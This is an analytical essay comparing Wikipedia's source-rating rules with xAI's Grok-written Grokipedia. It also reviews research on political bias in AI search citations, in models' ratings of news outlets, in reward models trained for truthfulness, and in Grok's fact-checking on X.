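Wikipedia's volunteer editors try to avoid false balance by deciding which sources are reliable before they decide how much space each view gets. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched a rival called Grokipedia. Its language model, Grok, writes the articles, apparently with much looser limits on sources. The two encyclopedias cover many of the same subjects, so comparing them gives some idea of how looser sourcing rules affect an encyclopedia.

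### How Wikipedia's rules fit together

Wikipedia's editors must use reliable sources, which are those with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy, write in neutral language, and avoid presenting opinions as facts. But Bayer (2024) points out in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps* that the core of the neutrality policy is giving due weight to the views those sources have published. Because the policy requires a neutral procedure, an unequal result for left and right doesn't breach it.

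A view that appears only in unreliable outlets therefore gets almost no space, however many people hold it. But a view can be included if it appears in any reliable source, including academic books and conservative newspapers, so restricting an outlet doesn't automatically exclude the opinions it publishes.

Editors debate particular outlets on a public noticeboard, sometimes through a formal process called a request for comment. Someone then judges what consensus the discussion has reached, and editors record the result on the "perennial sources" list, which dates from 2018. These are some of its ratings:

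| Rating | Left-leaning examples | Right-leaning examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | The Guardian, The Nation | The Daily Telegraph |
| No consensus | Salon, Jezebel | National Review |
| Generally unreliable | Daily Kos | The Federalist, The Daily Wire |
| Deprecated (generally prohibited) | Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone | The Daily Caller, Newsmax, the Daily Mail |

The Daily Mail became the first deprecated outlet in 2017. Editors who supported the decision cited poor fact-checking and fabrication, while opponents said the paper was reliable on some subjects. Editors can still cite a deprecated outlet for uncontroversial facts about itself. They also keep a spam blacklist of sites that people have persistently abused, usually by adding links to them. It includes Breitbart and Infowars, but also The Points Guy, a travel site, so being listed doesn't always reflect a site's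 politics or accuracy.

Wikipedia editors distinguish bias from unreliability, at least in principle. In 2010 they decided that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they stopped rating it generally reliable on politics and science, citing its coverage of COVID-19, climate change and supposed "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. By 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on politics and science, though not on other subjects.

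Wikipedia editors rate right-leaning outlets unreliable much more often than left-leaning ones. Of the 29 right-leaning outlets AllSides looked up, editors had rated 22 generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted, and had reached no consensus on five. They had rated 84% of the left-leaning outlets generally reliable.

Differences in quality probably explain part of this, since politically mixed panels also give outlets such as Breitbart low scores. But they may not explain all of it. Lay raters in the *Nature* study of Twitter suspensions rated the Daily Mail and the New York Post more favorably than Wikipedia's editors do, though perhaps only because the raters recognized the names. A fair test would compare the ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equally good factual records, which a count of outlets doesn't do.

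### The case against the source list

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, wants editors to abandon the list, one of nine proposals he published in September 2025. He argues in *Abolish source blacklists* that the list keeps out true stories that only disfavoured outlets report, excludes legitimate conservative and religious opinion, and drives conservative editors away. His examples include Hunter Biden's laptop and the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which he says Wikipedia dismissed or covered late.

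He would let editors cite almost any outlet, as long as they attribute controversial claims and acknowledge how different groups assess the source. He adds in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that articles should not take sides on divisive topics, even when one side dominates academia or the mainstream media.

Attribution works well for opinions, because a columnist's article is the best evidence of what she thinks, but less well for disputed facts. If an encyclopedia attributes one claim to epidemiologists and the opposite claim to a website, readers still have to work out which is true, and Koehler's experiments suggest that they will overestimate how divided the experts are. Like other famous scoops, Sanger's examples are a biased sample, because they leave out the false stories that the list excluded.

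Wikipedia's editors reply that the list is neither official policy nor a ban, and that anyone can read the discussions behind it. Sanger says they treat it as binding anyway, and some evidence supports him. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two thirds once editors deprecated or blacklisted its source. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson also describes how editors more supportive of conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism left as the rules tightened. Their departure could make later discussions of sources more one-sided, even if many earlier decisions were right.

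Editors have since banned Sanger indefinitely. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*, he told his 91,000 followers on X about a discussion of his proposed group for "intellectual diversity", and other editors saw this as an attempt to sway the outcome. Sanger called them a mob enforcing groupthink. The ban is not evidence for or against his views on sources.

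### Rozado's measurements

Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, tested Wikipedia's text instead of its source list. His report, published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, used 1,628 terms, most of them names of public figures and organisations from existing lists. He randomly sampled paragraphs that mention these terms and had the language model GPT-3.5 rate each mention as negative, neutral or positive.

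Rozado found that right-of-centre figures tended to be portrayed more negatively, a difference he calls mild to moderate. It appeared for American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and for Western prime ministers. It was negligible for British members of parliament and absent for American think tanks.

Bayer, who reviewed the report for the Wikipedia community's newspaper, The Signpost, takes it seriously but raises several objections. Rozado had checked that the model gave sensible results for words such as "prosperity" and "corruption", but apparently not that it agreed with human raters on political prose. Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations were American, although Wikipedia serves English speakers everywhere. Rozado also treated equal average sentiment as neutral, but an article that follows reliable sources in proportion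 will portray one side's politicians more negatively if those sources do.

The Australian results show how much a leader's individual record can matter. Tony Abbott had the most negative score of any Western leader and Scott Morrison had roughly the most positive, though both led the same centre-right party.

The report does establish a difference in tone, but the cause still needs to be explained. Researchers could investigate it by comparing each article with the sources it cites. If the article is harsher than its sources, the editors have added some of the harshness themselves. If the two match, the difference comes from the choice of sources or from what the politicians did, and researchers would then need to examine the source list.

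### What Grokipedia cites

In The Blaze's *How do you solve a problem like Wikipedia?*, Sanger says his nine proposals and an interview about them prompted Musk to announce Grokipedia the next day. Musk had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda".

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared Wikipedia with 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the total, collected within days of the launch. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. These remained very similar to the originals, while the rest differed more.

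| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sites that score 0.6 or more in Lin and colleagues' combined rating | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, among articles without the adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

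The first two rows measure Grokipedia against the list its supporters reject, so the third row is an important check, and its result is in the same direction. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he did this research independently. Most citations on both sites have no rating.

The figures for whole articles look more dramatic than those for citations, partly because Grokipedia's articles are much longer. It has almost twice as many citations in total, so each article has more chances to include a bad one. As a result, Grokipedia also has slightly more citations to generally reliable sources than Wikipedia does, but they make up a smaller share of its total. Its 100 most-cited sites include 19 academic ones, compared with two for Wikipedia.

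The additional weak sources are not all American or conservative. Grokipedia cited Infowars 34 times and Breitbart 566 times, but it cited the Chinese state newspaper Global Times 2,903 times and Swarajya, a Hindu nationalist magazine that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, 6,369 times. About a thousand citations linked to conversations with Grok itself that users had shared. One, in the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, began with a user asking for "some dirt" on him.

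Grokipedia's sourcing was worse on disputed subjects. Among 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial, 21.7% cited a blacklisted source, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia, according to figures DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Grokipedia's articles on current members of the US Congress and the British Parliament also had a smaller share of high-quality citations and a larger share of low-quality ones than Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis did not report citation quality by party, so we can't tell whether articles on one side's politicians had worse citations. They noted that the articles on Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal, both on the left, gave more prominence to controversies, but two examples don't establish a pattern.

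The article "Clinton body count" partly matches Sanger's proposal, since it names Infowars as the source of stories about the deaths of people connected to the Clintons. But it describes those stories as drawing on public records and witness accounts, without the warning that Sanger's plan would require about how unreliable the site is.

Ratings of sources don't show how many of Grokipedia's statements are false. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that many entries came almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that errors and poor sourcing appeared where entries differed from Wikipedia's. DiResta, who researches online influence, found that her own entry falsely claimed her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The entry relied on a writer who had spread the story. In this case a weak source led to a false statement about a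 living person, but an error rate can't be calculated from one case.

Grokipedia cites more right-leaning news than Wikipedia does, but it still relies heavily on the mainstream media, which its owner distrusts. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on Wikipedia's most-edited subjects. Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of the Grokipedia articles, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). The news outlets cited in these rewritten articles were further right than Wikipedia's, especially on religion and history, but still leaned left overall.

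### Language models as judges of neutrality

For an audit published in July 2026, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), took the articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. Four language models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does. The table shows the share of articles that each model rated neutral:

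| Judge | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% |

On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, usually in the politician's favour. Even Grok rated its own encyclopedia as slightly less neutral than Wikipedia.

The researchers then used experts' ratings of each politician's party to see which views went with favourable articles. On Grokipedia, politicians from economically right-wing parties got more favourable articles, and those from parties that support equality for gay people got less favourable ones. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support gay equality or immigration, and economic views made no significant difference. The parties' positions explained 22% of the variation in how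 favourable the articles were on Grokipedia and about 6% on Wikipedia.

The language models that rated the articles were given a definition of neutrality borrowed from Wikipedia, which could have favoured Wikipedia. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, which suggests that the definition had little effect. The models may still favour Wikipedia, because language models are often trained on its text and may rate its style as neutral. All four models gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and the researchers did not compare the ratings with human judgements. The direction of the gap between the two encyclopedias is therefore more convincing than its size.

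### How Grokipedia describes American politicians

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, studied only biographies of American politicians and measured which side each biography's author seemed to be on. For every sentence, a text classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's "lean" is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

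In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, by an average of 0.126. The same was true of 53% of 590 Democrats, but their average shift was 0.001. Across 98,013 biographies of all kinds of people, the average shift was 0.002, so the shift for Republicans was not a general feature of Grok's prose.

This looks like favouritism towards one party, but the politicians' own ideology explains most of it. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used a score based on their votes, with liberals below zero and conservatives above. For each point on that score, lean rose by 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia, about twice as steeply. The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is roughly

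$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227x$$

where *x* is the politician's score. A conservative at 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, and a liberal at −0.6 moves left by about 0.07. The shift is zero at about −0.3. Many Democrats are near that point, some on each side of it, which is why only about half of their biographies moved right, while nearly all Republicans are well above it.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. The stretching is clear, but the formula also moves a politician at exactly zero to the right by 0.067. Whether this shift counts as favouritism depends on whether zero is the political centre, which can't be determined from a score based on votes in Congress.

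They also found no sign that Grokipedia was especially favorable to Musk's allies. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for those in similarly contested races without its money. The groups had only 27 and 31 politicians, respectively, so a small extra shift for Musk's allies remains possible.

The main limitation is that the classifier cannot distinguish supporting a side from describing one. Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia's sentence adds that he is a "longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability that its author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The description is accurate, and a neutral writer might well include it. If Grokipedia's biographies say more about what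 politicians believe, their measured lean will rise with the politicians' ideology even if Grok takes no side. People would have to judge individual sentences to find out how much of the stretching is advocacy.

That may also explain an apparent conflict with the July audit, in which socially liberal politicians fared worse on Grokipedia. A biography that describes a politician's liberal causes at length can seem to have a liberal author and still portray her unfavourably. The two samples also come from different countries.

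### Differences in authorship and review

Besides using different sources, Grokipedia has one language model write its articles, while Wikipedia relies on many volunteers. xAI has not published the instructions it gives that model. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found that the narratives about politics and conspiracy theories in the two encyclopedias were largely the same, but that Grokipedia's language was more moralised and more focused on conflict. The model or its instructions could produce such a difference even if the sources were identical.

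Wikipedia and Grokipedia also correct mistakes differently. On Wikipedia, anyone can see past edits and the arguments about them, and can usually edit an article themselves. This doesn't guarantee neutrality. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* reports that 70,000 articles on American politics became more neutral on average, mostly because editors added new articles and only slightly because they revised existing ones.

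Grokipedia's readers can only suggest changes for Grok to review. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions in the three months after late April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add that the rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Someone with a false claim in their biography had no working way to get it removed.

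Grok appears to have rewritten much of Grokipedia in March 2026, and in the July audit's sample the average article had shrunk from about 15,500 words to 6,500. The shifts that Koch and Posztos measured were almost the same in November as in February, but the citation figures date from Grokipedia's first week and may no longer be accurate.

For these reasons, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from sourcing rules. Grokipedia replaced human editors with a model and loosened the limits on sources, but it was no more neutral than Wikipedia by the measures researchers have used, and it cited weaker sources. To isolate the effect of sourcing, researchers could have one model write the same articles twice, once with Wikipedia's source list and once without, and ask fact-checkers and readers from both parties to judge the results without knowing which was which.

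## Which sources AI systems cite and trust

A chatbot that searches the web chooses its sources separately for each question, and its developer seldom publishes a list of trusted outlets like the one Wikipedia's editors keep. Researchers therefore have to infer its preferences by studying the links in its answers or by asking the underlying model to judge outlets and political statements.

### Citations in AI search

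Yang analysed 366,087 citations that 12 models made between March and May 2025 on AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. About 9% of the citations led to news sites, and the table breaks these down by political leaning and quality. Leaning is based on the DomainDemo audience scores, and quality on Lin and colleagues' combined rating with a cut-off of 0.5. The last column covers only outlets with a rating.

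| Provider | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

All three providers' models almost never cited right-leaning outlets. Their other news citations went to outlets that Yang classes as left-leaning or centrist. The centrist group includes the New York Times and the Guardian, so many conservatives would say the left-leaning column understates how often the models cited left-leaning outlets. But that column also includes outlets that have little to do with American politics, such as Le Monde, the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina. Their scores reflect who shares them in the United States, not their political position at home.

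Not all of the low-quality sources were partisan. Google's models cited indiatimes.com, which counts as centrist and low-quality, more often than any other news site.

OpenAI's models cited the best sources and the fewest partisan ones on either side, largely because Reuters and the Associated Press supplied 35% of their news citations. Relying on news agencies may be the easiest way to be accurate without favouring one side's newspapers, but it leaves readers with a narrow range of reporting and very little opinion.

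Yang also used 9,098 English-language answers that cited news to check whether the questions explained the pattern. The preference for left-leaning over right-leaning outlets remained after he controlled for the topic and purpose of the question and the user's country. But most of the questions were not political, so the study provides little evidence about what these systems cite when someone asks about abortion or a carbon tax.

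In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets significantly affected which answer users preferred, while longer answers did better. A developer who trained a system only on such preferences would have little reason to improve its sources.

### Quality, bias or access

The right-leaning share could be tiny because few right-leaning outlets are good enough, because the systems treat good ones unfairly, or both. Citation counts alone can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose one chatbot's search finds 400 well-rated articles from left-leaning outlets and 30 from right-leaning ones, and the chatbot cites 10% of each group. Another chatbot's search finds 400 and 100, and it cites 10% of the left-leaning articles but only 3% of the right-leaning ones. Both chatbots cite 40 left-leaning articles and three right-leaning ones,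 even though only the first treats equally good outlets equally.

To separate the two cases, a researcher needs the full list of articles that the system retrieved as well as those it cited. The researcher could then compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same quality score. An experiment that gives the system the same article under different outlets' names would be a better test. Neither test would detect bias in the search that produced the list, so the researcher would have to check that step separately. Yang acknowledges that nobody can identify the causes by observing a commercial system from outside.

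Licensing deals and blocking complicate the comparison. OpenAI has licensing agreements with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios, Time, The Atlantic and the Spanish company that owns El País. All six outlets are among the ten news sources its models cited most. The agreement with the Spanish company would also explain why AS, its sports newspaper, came seventh, which is hard to explain by quality or politics. During the 2024 election campaign, the American state broadcaster VOA reported that, according to NewsGuard, two thirds of high-quality news sites blocked AI models from using their coverage. An outlet that a chatbot never cites may therefore have refused permission.

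### What search engines supply

Many AI systems start from a conventional search index, so the bias may enter before the language model receives any sources. Rönnback and colleagues compared four search engines in the spring of 2024, using 1,297 queries about LGBTIQ+ issues and people in Britain, Germany and France. On Google and Bing, about 16% of the results from right-leaning outlets were low-credibility by NewsGuard's standard, compared with under 1% of those from left-leaning or neutral outlets. The share for right-leaning outlets was 63% on Yandex, a Russian search engine, and 72% on Mojeek, a small British one that favours less well-known sites.

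Even the engines with the best results therefore show a gap between left and right. But about 84% of the right-leaning results on Google and Bing passed the test, so developers can find credible conservative sources. How reliable right-leaning sources look depends heavily on which engine ranks them.

A search engine that gives more room to the right without selecting for quality can also return more low-credibility results, as Mojeek and Yandex did. For queries about topics, both returned nearly twice as many right-leaning results as left-leaning ones. Mojeek's first page averaged 2.9 low-credibility results and Yandex's averaged 1.9, compared with 0.3 on Google and 0.1 on Bing. When the query used a hostile phrase such as "gay agenda" rather than "gay rights", the share of results from sites with a record of disinformation rose from 2% to 14% on Yandex and from 0.1% to 1.4% on Google. These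 figures come from one subject, on which campaigners run many websites, and the gap might be smaller for taxation or transport.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search tools with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, most of them derived from topics trending in the United States. Based on Media Bias/Fact Check scores, the results from all eight leaned left on average, and the AI tools' results were no more credible than those from Google and Bing.

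The credibility ranking depends heavily on a few sites that are not news outlets. Wikipedia accounted for 32% of all rated links and scored slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Gemini came last because 41% of its rated citations went to Wikipedia. Bing came first partly because 28% of its rated links led to bing.com and another 9% to cambridge.org. So the study is weak evidence about which tool cites the best journalism.

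In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while traditional search engines listed 10.3. One partisan outlet matters more in a list of four than in a list of ten, and readers of a finished summary may never open any of the sources. Zhang and colleagues call Grok the least neutral tool because only 16% of its answers had sources with an average political score of zero. By that measure, an answer whose sources lean very slightly counts as no more neutral than one that cites only extremists.

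Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found a difference in the other direction. They compared the sources in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, with the ordinary results for the same queries. The summaries cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. They also cited significantly more low-credibility sources, a category that included medium-credibility outlets. Only about a fifth of the links led to sites with a rating.

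An earlier audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala, which Yang describes, had a similar result. They sent more than 80,000 queries from 11 countries with elections to Google News and an AI search tool. The AI tool's sources leaned slightly less to the left, but more of them were low-quality, and the gap in quality was widest for queries about right-wing parties. In both studies, the system that leaned less to the left also had lower-quality sources. We would expect this if reliable outlets lean left on average, but neither study shows that the additional right-leaning sources were the low-quality ones.

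### Failures before the 2026 midterms

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises an audit by NewsGuard analysts, published in POLITICO Magazine in September 2026, of whether chatbots cite partisan websites that look like local newspapers. The analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

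Two of these publications covered the Senate race in Alaska under names that did not show voters who was behind them. A group called American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator.

ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The percentages imply that each chatbot gave 24 answers, and that ChatGPT cited such sites in 17 and Grok in 7. With so few answers, small differences between the other chatbots mean little.

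Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. These figures add up to the total of 48.2%, which suggests that no answer cited sites from both sides.

Here the left supplied about three times as much of the misleading sourcing as the right, the reverse of the pattern in most studies of low-credibility news. NewsGuard attributes this to progressive networks publishing much more often during the period. If that is correct, the chatbots could have produced the imbalance without any political preference, by citing whatever was plentiful and looked like local news. The right could then reverse the result by publishing more.

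The analysts built their questions around these sites, so the 48.2% figure is not an estimate for ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots. Ratings are of limited use against sites that nobody has rated yet. The Alaska Independent registered its web address on 30 May 2026, less than four months before the audit appeared. A filter based on ratings could keep out such a new site only by blocking all unrated sites, which would also exclude genuine new local papers.

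NewsGuard found in 2025 that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites that imitate them, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company deliberately includes leading prompts and prompts a propagandist might use, because the stakes are highest there. Its audits therefore measure how easily someone can mislead a chatbot, and they overstate how often an ordinary user gets a false answer.

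A chatbot may cite a propaganda site while rejecting its claims, so a count of bad citations can exaggerate the harm. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or left a false premise unchallenged. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page offered false information. Although the search engines' test was easier to pass, the chatbots failed less often. They still cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates to the search engines.

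Another test in 2026 had much worse results. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed only on bias or sources, where reasonable judges can disagree. The newsletter anchorchange, whose author is one of the experts on the project, lists citing a foreign state-controlled outlet among the failures, but NPR's results suggest that such a citation is sometimes harmless. The 36% is therefore more informative than the 90%. It is also worrying, because in a poll for the same newsletter, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it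 to check facts.

Conservative critics object to how chatbots use respectable sources as well as to which ones they choose. Fox News cited a ChatGPT answer about the Senate race in Maine that mentioned the Democratic candidate's old Reddit posts but concentrated on Republicans' use of them in attack ads and didn't say what he had written. The answer's first source on the subject was a subscriber-only Bangor Daily News article. Rating outlets would not have revealed this problem, because the complaint is about emphasis. One answer can't show whether chatbots treat Republicans' embarrassments the same way, but researchers could easily test this with matched pairs of scandals.

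Companies also decide which political questions their systems answer. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, between two rounds of a study, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election queries in incognito mode and began returning only links. Aral and colleagues found the opposite change for COVID-19. In the seven countries that already had AI Overviews, the summaries answered 1% of the COVID-19 queries in their sample in late 2024 and 66% a year later. Only half of these answers showed any references, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. Aral and colleagues attribute the change to President Trump's order against federal pressure on platforms, but their only evidence for this is the timing, and the sample included just 74 COVID-19 queries.

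### How models rate news outlets

Researchers can get closer to a model's own preferences by asking it to rate outlets. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining the word. The models agreed with 85% to 97% of NewsGuard's "unreliable" ratings. They were less consistent on the outlets NewsGuard considers reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of those unreliable.

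Loru and colleagues then drew samples with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable outlets from the left, right and centre. All three models classified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable substantially more often than reliable left-leaning or centrist ones. They also tended to overrate the reliability of left-leaning and centrist outlets.

The models may have absorbed a political prejudice from their training, but they may also have used political leaning as a shortcut for judging reliability. Suppose 80% of left-leaning outlets and 40% of right-leaning ones are reliable, and a homepage gives no other clue. A model that always chose the more probable answer would call every left-leaning outlet reliable and every right-leaning one unreliable. It would be right about 80% of the left-leaning outlets and 60% of the right-leaning ones, but applying each group's base rate to its individual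 members would be unfair to the reliable right-leaning outlets, all of which it would call unreliable.

The models' stated reasons partly fit this account. When asked which words on a homepage had influenced them, the models often listed "trump", "deep state" and "conservative" for outlets they rated unreliable. A homepage also lacks much of what NewsGuard looks at, such as a record of corrections. Giving the models that record and a sample of articles should shrink the gap if they relied on a shortcut, whereas the gap would be more likely to remain if they were prejudiced.

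Part of the gap could also come from treating reliability as yes or no. Right-leaning outlets generally had lower NewsGuard scores in the tweets that Angermaier and colleagues studied. If the same was true in Loru and colleagues' sample, many of the right-leaning outlets labeled "reliable" may have barely met the threshold, and a model could reasonably assign them lower confidence. Comparing outlets with exactly the same score would remove this problem.

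Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, compared how six models responded to users' support for different news outlets, using Ad Fontes's full scales for reliability and political leaning. He told the models that the user was, for example, promoting a particular outlet on social media, or refusing to speak to an uncle who opposed it. He then coded each reply as praise, neutral advice or criticism. Before he controlled for trustworthiness, the models were less favourable to right-leaning outlets. Afterwards, political leaning had no significant effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. He concludes that most of the models were biased mainly against untrustworthy sources.

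The exceptions matter more than Peterson suggests by calling them small. His scale for political leaning runs from −28 to 44, so the effect of a single point looks tiny. By his coefficients, if two outlets were equally trustworthy but one was 40 points further to the right, its odds of a more approving reply were about 21% lower with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30% lower with Llama 3 and 41% lower with Qwen 1.5. With AllSides' ratings of leaning instead, the effect disappeared for Gemini but remained for the other two.

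The two studies suggest that differences in trustworthiness explain much of the apparent bias against right-leaning outlets, but that some models have a further bias that these differences don't explain. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and praising a user's plan is different from choosing a citation, so neither study shows whether a current chatbot would pass over a reliable conservative newspaper.

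### Truthfulness training and political preference

If accurate sources lean left, training a model to prefer true statements might push it left too. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* using reward models, which score possible answers. Developers use these scores to train a chatbot to give better answers.

The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on each of four sets of true and false statements, making 12 combinations. The sets consisted of science questions, facts drawn from Wikipedia, questions designed to draw false answers from models, and 4,000 simple statements that other models had written. Each reward model scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning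 statements got the higher average score. The gap was usually wider for larger models.

One explanation is that left-leaning positions are more often true. The differences between topics don't fit this very well. Adding Fulay and colleagues' coefficient for each topic to the overall one gives these gaps for the reward models trained on truthfulness:

| Topic | Side with the higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
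| Labour unions | Left | 0.23 |
| Climate change | Left | 0.07 |
| Taxation | Right | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Right | 0.15 |

The largest gaps are on unions and the death penalty, where people disagree mostly about values. If accuracy produced the preference, we would expect the largest gap on climate change, where the scientific evidence is clearest.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether political opinions in the training data caused the preference. They found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the preference remained after they removed it. They also tested whether style was the cause, since false statements and right-leaning ones might share some feature such as more frequent use of "not". They trained a much simpler model that learns only from short sequences of words. It showed a similar political preference on the simple generated statements,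 but not consistently on the other three datasets, so style probably explains only part of the result.

The preference may instead predate the truthfulness training. All 12 reward models started from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on a text collection called The Pile. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in a sample from a version of The Pile. In the paper's six datasets, the ratio ranged from about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated strongly (0.88) with those expressed by the models studied. Pythia may therefore have associated left-leaning language with factually accurate text, and the truthfulness training may have brought this association out.

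A correlation across eight issues can't establish that the data caused the models' views, and most documents in every sample were politically neutral. A surplus of left-leaning text also doesn't show how accurate that text is.

Another possible cause is the political statements, which GPT-3.5 wrote. If it made the left-leaning ones sound slightly more factual, a reward model could prefer them for that reason alone. Researchers could check this by asking supporters of each side to write the statements. They could also train Pythia on a task unrelated to truth, such as recognising correct spelling. If the left-leaning preference still appeared, truthfulness could not be the cause.

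Until someone separates these explanations, the study is good evidence that training a model only for accuracy can give it a political preference, but poor evidence that left-wing views are correct. Developers can test for political preferences after such training, especially on questions of value, where higher accuracy doesn't justify them.

### Grok as a fact-checker

On X, users can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and a similar Perplexity account between February and September 2025. They then hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026)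 gives the study's figure for Grok as about 54%.

With either figure, Grok agreed with a professional nearly as often as another professional would have. The professionals often disagreed about which verdict was correct, so Grok wasn't necessarily wrong about 42% of the posts. People may tend to ask for checks on the harder cases.

The people who asked Grok for checks were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. If users mostly question their opponents' posts, Grok will check a disproportionate number of posts by Democrats, and a simple count of its "false" verdicts could make Democrats look less accurate than they are. The share of each party's checked posts that Grok calls false would be a fairer measure, but it would still depend on which posts people chose to question, as with Community Notes.

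In Wack and Warren's sample of requests from January and February 2026, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true, so it does not simply agree with the person who doubts a post. In a check on 600 requests, a Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding claims it could not resolve. This agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes.

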